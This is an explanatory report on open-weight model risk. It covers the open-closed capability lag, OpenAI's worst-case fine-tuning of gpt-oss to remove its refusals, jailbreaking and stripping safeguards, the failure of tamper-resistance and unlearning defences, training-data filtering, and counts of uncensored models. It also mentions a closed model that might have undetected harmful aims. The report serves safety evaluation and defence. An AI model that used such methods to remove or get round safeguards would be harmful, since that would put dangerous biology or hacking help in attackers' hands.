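The lag on release day can understate how long people waited for an open model with a given ability. Claude Fable 5 reached Amazon Ergo's score of 323 on June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score on November 4, 148 days later. Kimi was only 64 days behind at release, but anyone who wanted to download a model of that strength had to wait almost five months, unless another open model reached 323 in between. A new open model usually passes several levels of ability at once, and its release-day lag measures only the highest. Closed models reached the lower levels earlier, so the wait for those was longer.

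The longer wait is the more useful figure for defenders, who want to know how long after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model it will appear in one that anybody can modify. That delay depends on where in the leap the ability lies.

### Why the estimates differ

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures forwards from the closed model. It found that GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2 was released, but yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind by looking back from it to the newer GPT-5.4. The two results are compatible because they compare GLM-5.2 with different closed models.

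The choice of tests also affects whether open models appear to be catching up. Cloutier and colleagues argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark reflects what was hard when it was written. They divide the history into three eras and test each with its own benchmarks. By their count, open models needed 8.5 months to catch OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed model built for step-by-step reasoning, and then 4.8 and 6 months to catch two early models of the current era, in which models work as agents. Their conclusion that the catch-up time halves with every era seems too strong, since there are only three eras and both of the latest figures are more than half of 8.5. yaroslavvb also finds that the gap has narrowed, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently, whereas Epoch's average rose slightly.

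All of these indexes may overstate the ability of open models. A developer can train a model on material that closely resembles a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability at other work. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and so considers its own estimate of the gap probably too low. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American companies do, because they want to appear always close behind. He still considers the models strong, and calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but the staff there kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because the products built around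 it were better.

The gap also varies widely between abilities, and a single figure averages over those differences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 topped a public ranking for website code on release, so open models had no lag in that field. But the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts scattered through a text about as long as ten novels, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 41% of the time. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades, so its account of open models' weaknesses is more credible. Lambert names two unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open models were very far behind in April 2026. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months is a better guide than any general index.

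The indexes also leave out models that companies have built but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days to release Claude Fable 5, assuming that the model behind it finished training in mid-February. Counting from the end of training would lengthen the wait for an open model as strong as Fable 5 by almost four months, minus the time Moonshot spent preparing its own release. The companies' private lead may also be growing. A study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Discussing the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the speed-up is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

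An unreleased model gives its developer more warning of what is coming, but it doesn't help a hospital's security team much unless the developer shares the model, or lessons from it, before release.

### From months to task length

Four months sounds short, but AI can change a lot in that time. METR offers a way to express the difference. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. If an open model is L months behind, the closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

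2^(L / 3.6).

| Lag | Doublings | Closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 months (Epoch's average) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 175 days (Amazon Ergo at release) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 months (Epoch's stricter count) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 7 months (upper figure for hacking) | 1.9 | 3.8 |

If the best closed model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours, an open model four months behind has the same chance on a task that takes about 11 hours, and one seven months behind has it on a task that takes about 6 hours.

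The conversion assumes that horizons grew at a steady rate throughout the lag, and that open models trail by as many months on METR's tasks as on the general indexes. Mozilla's estimate gives some support to the second assumption, since it used METR's own data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's figure. Mozilla's factor was only 1.74 because it used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability.

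The gap in scores on Epoch AI's index provides a rough check. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, a gap of 8 points is 1.6 doublings, or a factor of 3.0. That is close to the 3.2 implied by Epoch's stricter count of six months, and it suggests that 2.2 is somewhat low because Epoch treats ties so leniently in its main figure.

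The factor is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which would put the factor for four months between 2.0 and 2.4. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error that scales every model's horizon equally cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

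It is less clear what a factor of 2.2 means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This irregularity lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below what leading models now manage, so it should not distort present comparisons much. Ramez Naam makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, because real work is messier than tasks a computer can mark. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict.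 If ability at real work doubles more slowly than every 3.6 months, a model four months behind trails by less than a factor of 2.2 on it.

Whatever the exact factor, a lag protects people only from tasks that the closed model can do and the open one cannot. In the example above, the lead delays an attack that would take a skilled person 20 hours, but the open model can probably already carry out one that would take 5.

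### Open versus closed, not unaligned versus aligned

The commercial argument depends on unaligned models lagging behind aligned ones, but nobody in this literature has measured such a lag. The indexes score models on mathematics, code, knowledge and office work. They do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests or has aims of its own, so an open model with its refusals intact gets the same score as a closed model with the same skills.

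Stripped models trail the best closed models by at least roughly the open-closed lag, and people who want to run one on a home computer have to settle for a much smaller and weaker model. But a criminal who jailbreaks Claude Fable 5.2 has the strongest public model, with no lag. And if a closed model had harmful aims that its developer had failed to detect, the unaligned model would be ahead.

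## gpt-oss: what a developer found when it removed its own safeguards

These indexes don't measure how much harm an open-weight model could do once someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI tried to estimate this before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Its researchers made private copies of the larger model, trained them to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and tested them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

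Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. That rate is of little use for judging an open release, because a determined attacker will alter the model before using it.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars for computing. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $4 million, so this attacker may lack expertise more than money.

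The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to imitate the most capable attackers. One part of the training only removed refusals. Afterwards, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rest was meant to make the model better at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights or detailed instructions for making them.

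### Why refusals come off

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes how it uses the knowledge it gained in pre-training but doesn't remove that knowledge. A model that can explain how to grow cells or find a bug in a program already has most of what it needs to answer a harmful question on the same subject. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to undo behavior the model learned late, in a small part of its training, and doesn't have to teach it anything new.

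Researchers have tried to make the habit harder to undo. Casper and colleagues report that even the strongest of these defences have withstood only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights) of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers tested them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences.

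### Larger models have more to uncover

OpenAI studied one model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared models of many sizes with and without their safeguards. It used Meta's Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They measured how often each version complied with requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Separately, they measured its knowledge of those fields with multiple-choice questions that were harmless in themselves, so that refusals would not affect the score. They then multiplied the two:

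effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

Suppose, for simplicity, that compliance was 5% before stripping and 95% after it at every model size. The smallest model's dangerous capability would then rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap is 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. It grows in this example only because larger models contain more knowledge, since stripping is assumed to work equally well at every size.

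A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would see almost no increase in danger as its models grew, because the figure stays near zero. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, complying with many more dangerous requests than the others even with its safeguards in place. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but two families are too few to show that it holds generally.

The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25% right and, with a compliance rate of 95%, would score 0.24. Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is less accurate, their measure overstates the danger. The measure is best for comparing versions of a model, and it can't show how many people could do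 harm with one.

### What stripping costs in ability

If removing safeguards badly damaged a model, the modified models would lag behind the originals, and the commercial argument would be stronger. Dombrowski and colleagues tested for damage with 100 harmless trivia questions, using another AI model to grade the answers. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to the larger models. Editing the weights directly had hardly any effect on quality. The multiple-choice scores showed no significant damage from either method, so a developer relying on those alone would have missed the damage from fine-tuning.

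OpenAI's result suggests that skilled developers can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards with little loss of capability. A large model with its safeguards skillfully removed therefore seems to be about as capable as the original.

There is less evidence about long tasks. A model could still answer trivia well but have become slightly less reliable at each step of a job that takes hours, where small errors add up. OpenAI's hacking tests are closer to such work, and the altered model did at least as well on them as the original.

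### Biology: near o3, below the experts on procedures

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. The table shows the scores of human experts on OpenAI's four main tests and how the altered gpt-oss compared.

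| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple choice on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | Within about a point |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (80th percentile) | Below both | Below |
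| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

On the long written answers, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, and the altered model beat the experts. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web better.

OpenAI's documents differ slightly on the results for the hands-on questions. Wallace and colleagues, who used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release, put the altered model one point ahead of o3. OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Either way, the two models scored about the same. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, in which the altered gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 on average.

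The model was weakest at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill that may matter more to a novice than knowing facts. It also could not process a photograph of a failed experiment, because gpt-oss handles only text.

### Hacking: little to unlock

Malicious fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The main test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the altered model still scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks, and every model scored zero without help.

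The original gpt-oss never refused in these hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. These weaknesses aren't specific to hacking, and developers work hard to fix them because paying customers want models that can finish long jobs. A model with better general ability is therefore likely to be better at hacking too, even if nobody fine-tunes it for that.

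An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

### From test scores to laboratory work

High scores on biology tests matter only if the model also helps someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

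The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. The models ran without the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people who had AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence, although o3 had outscored at least 80% of experts on OpenAI's hands-on questions.

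But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably did not increase it tenfold.

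Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between test scores and results. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do the physical work. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

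The altered gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 in biology, so the release of gpt-oss in August 2025 probably did not make the average novice much more dangerous. The trial is weaker evidence about exceptional people. Someone planning an attack might be much more able or persistent than a typical student volunteer, and a trial of 153 people could miss a large benefit to one person in a thousand. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Models might help with those steps, but the steps are also additional obstacles for an attacker.

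The trial can show even less about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, where many participants got stuck, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the trial, was available only for the last two weeks or so. By the time the results came out in February 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which was about level with GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. A trial can take so long to run and publish that open-weight models catch up with the closed models it tested. Neither results about mid-2025 models nor higher test scores alone can establish whether the models of late 2026 are safe, so finding out would take new trials.

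### How the results fed into the release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune it to "High" capability, a level defined in the company's safety policy. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology or hacking.

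OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025 it began treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months, an open model with similar abilities would have been expected between November 2025 and January 2026. Within half a year of gpt-oss's release, the finding that it fell short of High would then have been weak evidence about open models in general.

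OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they could not already get from other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so OpenAI thought the added risk was small. The researchers had not fine-tuned these three models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what the models could do, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

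The Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. SecureBio had time to compare the altered gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model, and found the altered gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points better.

This reasoning is sound for one release but risky as a general rule. Suppose each new open model beats the last by 2 points on a test with a 3-point margin of error. No single release is a significant advance, but ten add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say developers should consider the absolute level of danger as well as the increase from each release.

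Outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's judgement about the model's absolute level of capability. The company invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI adopted nine of those. METR thought the company had fully addressed five of the six it considered most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

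METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to improvements OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which an attacker could use without paying for the training. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

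The "worst-case" tests may also understate what a better-equipped attacker could get out of the model, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data and gave it only basic tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour after tampering as an unsolved problem. The experiment is good evidence of what a strong team could do with gpt-oss in mid-2025, but it can't set an upper limit for later years, when attackers may have better methods.

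### Other developers

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models, each from a different developer, released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing what would happen if someone tampered with its model, though the other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

The American company Thinking Machines has since published a comparable assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. Like OpenAI, the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Because it did not think comparing abilities was enough, it also considered whether the models' handling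 of media other than text, or the ease of adapting them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues urged developers to treat worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. Z.AI helped produce their framework but had reported no such test in the documentation for GLM-4.5, its model in the 2025 survey.

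## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI could elicit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology because the model had acquired it in pre-training and its refusals only hid it. If a model has never learned a subject, copies with the refusals removed don't know it either, so an attacker has to teach them the subject first.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to put the knowledge back.

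### The filter and the models

A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little compute on each one. Its first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, compiled the list from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data.

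A word like "pathogen" also appears in many harmless texts, so in the second stage a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. Running both stages throughout took 0.83% as much computing as the training itself.

The models each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised material. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase the filter's second stage cleared some of the flagged documents, so they removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

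To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

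| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model, which could reflect leftover knowledge or just skill at guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it probably isn't a benefit of filtering.

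The unfiltered model had little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it got half the questions right on the standard version of the test, and used the rest of their computing on the filters. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a small amount of knowledge out of a model of modest ability.

### How much retraining the protection withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the documents they had used to build the blocklist. They made two passes through the collection, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' performance on biology improved somewhat but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

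For comparison, the researchers gave the unfiltered model a defence called circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing whenever a text concerns the forbidden subject. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid it, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as earlier defences.

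Casper overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford (2025) press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The models did improve under attack, and the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour, and it used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. By contrast, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss.

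O'Brien and colleagues concede that extra steps are easy for an attacker, but they hope that the right material will be hard to find. Creating the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous texts would take rarer expertise. They also withheld the documents that their filter removed, which would have given an attacker a head start. Their hope is reasonable if the attacker is a lone amateur, but much weaker if the attacker is a state or a well-funded group with its own biologists. Nobody has measured how good the material has to be before fine-tuning on it works.

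### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user pastes that fact into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but every defence the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the models and provided the abstracts.

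Deep Ignorance (2025) argued in a footnote that it mattered little if a filtered model could use a dangerous paper the user gave it, because a person who can easily find the paper can read it without the model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position, and worries that Deep Ignorance gave too rosy a picture of filtering. The footnote's argument was about a chatbot that answers questions. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting enormous help from Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock, despite already knowing how to program. An agent that can read a paper and then plan weeks of work from it offers far more than the paper does, even to somebody who understands the paper.

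A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be at a disadvantage when searching for it. Human experts are better than laypeople at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before or during the most expensive part of training, so developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished model. "Unlearning" methods try to do this by training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject. Tamper-resistant training goes further by simulating attacks, so that the model learns to keep its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it.

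Neither has held up for more than several hundred steps when other researchers attacked it. Casper and colleagues say one likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of simulated attacks, and real attackers can choose a different one. They also raise the possibility that no later training can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

Teaching a model falsehoods has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

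Casper and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried a simple version that November, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical text, but at intervals during pre-training they showed the model some of it and adjusted the weights to make its predictions of that text worse. For a model with 1 billion weights to catch up with an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The result is promising for a method that takes little compute, but it comes from the designers' own attacks, and earlier defences also looked good when only their designers had tested them.

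### Does it work in larger models?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn more from a few documents that the filter misses.

The best evidence on size comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and also used medicine as a stand-in. They measured the protection as a slowdown in computing:

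slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

Removing whole documents slowed the largest model by a factor of about 30, while removing only the medical words and phrases within them slowed it by a factor of over 7,000. Both figures rose with model size, so filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams and did not get noticeably worse in other subjects.

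The figure of 30 is the better guide to *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents. Neither figure measures how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford tested that separately and found filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, a result close to that of O'Brien and colleagues.

Anthropic also reported good results from filtering in 2025, but OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues cannot say why, partly because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how. The breadth of the subject may also matter, since filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within them. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viral genomes, but other researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous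 abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so it is unclear how much of the protection the fine-tuning undid.

A reader of O'Brien's original announcement argued that a very capable model that knows enough physics and chemistry could work out the missing parts for itself, and that preventing this would mean crippling its general reasoning. The reader conceded that the models of 2025 were bad at such inferences. Given what AI has since done in mathematics, it would be unwise to count on that weakness now, though results in biology depend on experiments as well as reasoning. Experiments on models with 2 or 7 billion weights cannot show whether a much more capable model could fill in what was left out.

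### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data is much better at keeping a model from learning dangerous knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise information to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. So filtering does not align a model in the sense of making it refuse harmful requests, and a filtered model may try to help a terrorist but lack the knowledge to succeed.

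Hacking depends less on rare facts. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to find it and understand what it lets someone do, which is most of what an attacker needs. Most of the rest is general skill at long tasks, and lacking that skill held gpt-oss back. A filter can remove malware and guides to breaking into systems from the training data, but removing programming too would ruin the product.

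Moonshot found hacking material in the text and practice tasks it used for later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed it while keeping general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

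Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33. The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot attributed the rise to better coding data in general. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while general coding keeps improving.

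This was not a full test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pre-training. Filtering the training data from the start might do more. O'Brien wants to know whether a model can lose its knowledge of attacks and still be good at software engineering, and recalls once expecting biology to be just as difficult.

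### What filtering would do for the commercial argument

Step 4 of the commercial argument is weak because a stripped copy of a model keeps the original's abilities, but the copy would also lack any knowledge the original lacked. If developers filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, open models could stay a few months behind closed ones in coding and mathematics but fall much further behind in dangerous biology. Defenders would then have longer to prepare in biology, where Barak is less confident of their chances than in hacking.

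Developers have little commercial reason to filter their training data, even though filtering costs little. Hardly any customers would notice that a model lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and those working on vaccines might notice and object. Strength in biology is also a selling point. Moonshot's launch results, reprinted by ITHome in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, include a biology benchmark on which K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, about level with the leading closed models.

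Z.AI illustrates how weak the pressure is. It recommended filtering in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, yet it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer uses its own judgement to decide whether to release a model, with no shared standard.

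Reputation and politics give companies some motive to restrict their models. A DeepSeek researcher told a Chinese government conference in November 2026 that the company was exploring limits on some of its models' abilities. Moonshot announced its curbs about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, though the timing does not prove a connection. News coverage led with the curbs, and much of it omitted the jump from 33 to 81, so a company can earn favorable coverage with a filter that achieves little. O'Brien worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, and says that Moonshot could plausibly be accused of "safetywashing".

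One developer's filtering also offers little protection if others don't filter. On the same hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, more than the filtered Kimi, and an attacker can choose the less restricted model. Even if every developer began filtering out dangerous biology, the unfiltered models already on people's computers would still contain it. Someone could get the facts from an old model and give them to a new one that reasons better.

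## Uncensored models and the hardware needed to run them

An old or uncensored model is dangerous only if someone can run it. The strongest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer, and the models that fit on one are weaker. The number of people who gain a given ability therefore depends on the hardware it requires, as well as on whether anyone has published the weights.

### Counting uncensored models

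Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak". On September 9, 2025, there were 8,608 such models, posted by 1,303 accounts, with a combined 43.1 million recorded downloads. They made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads.

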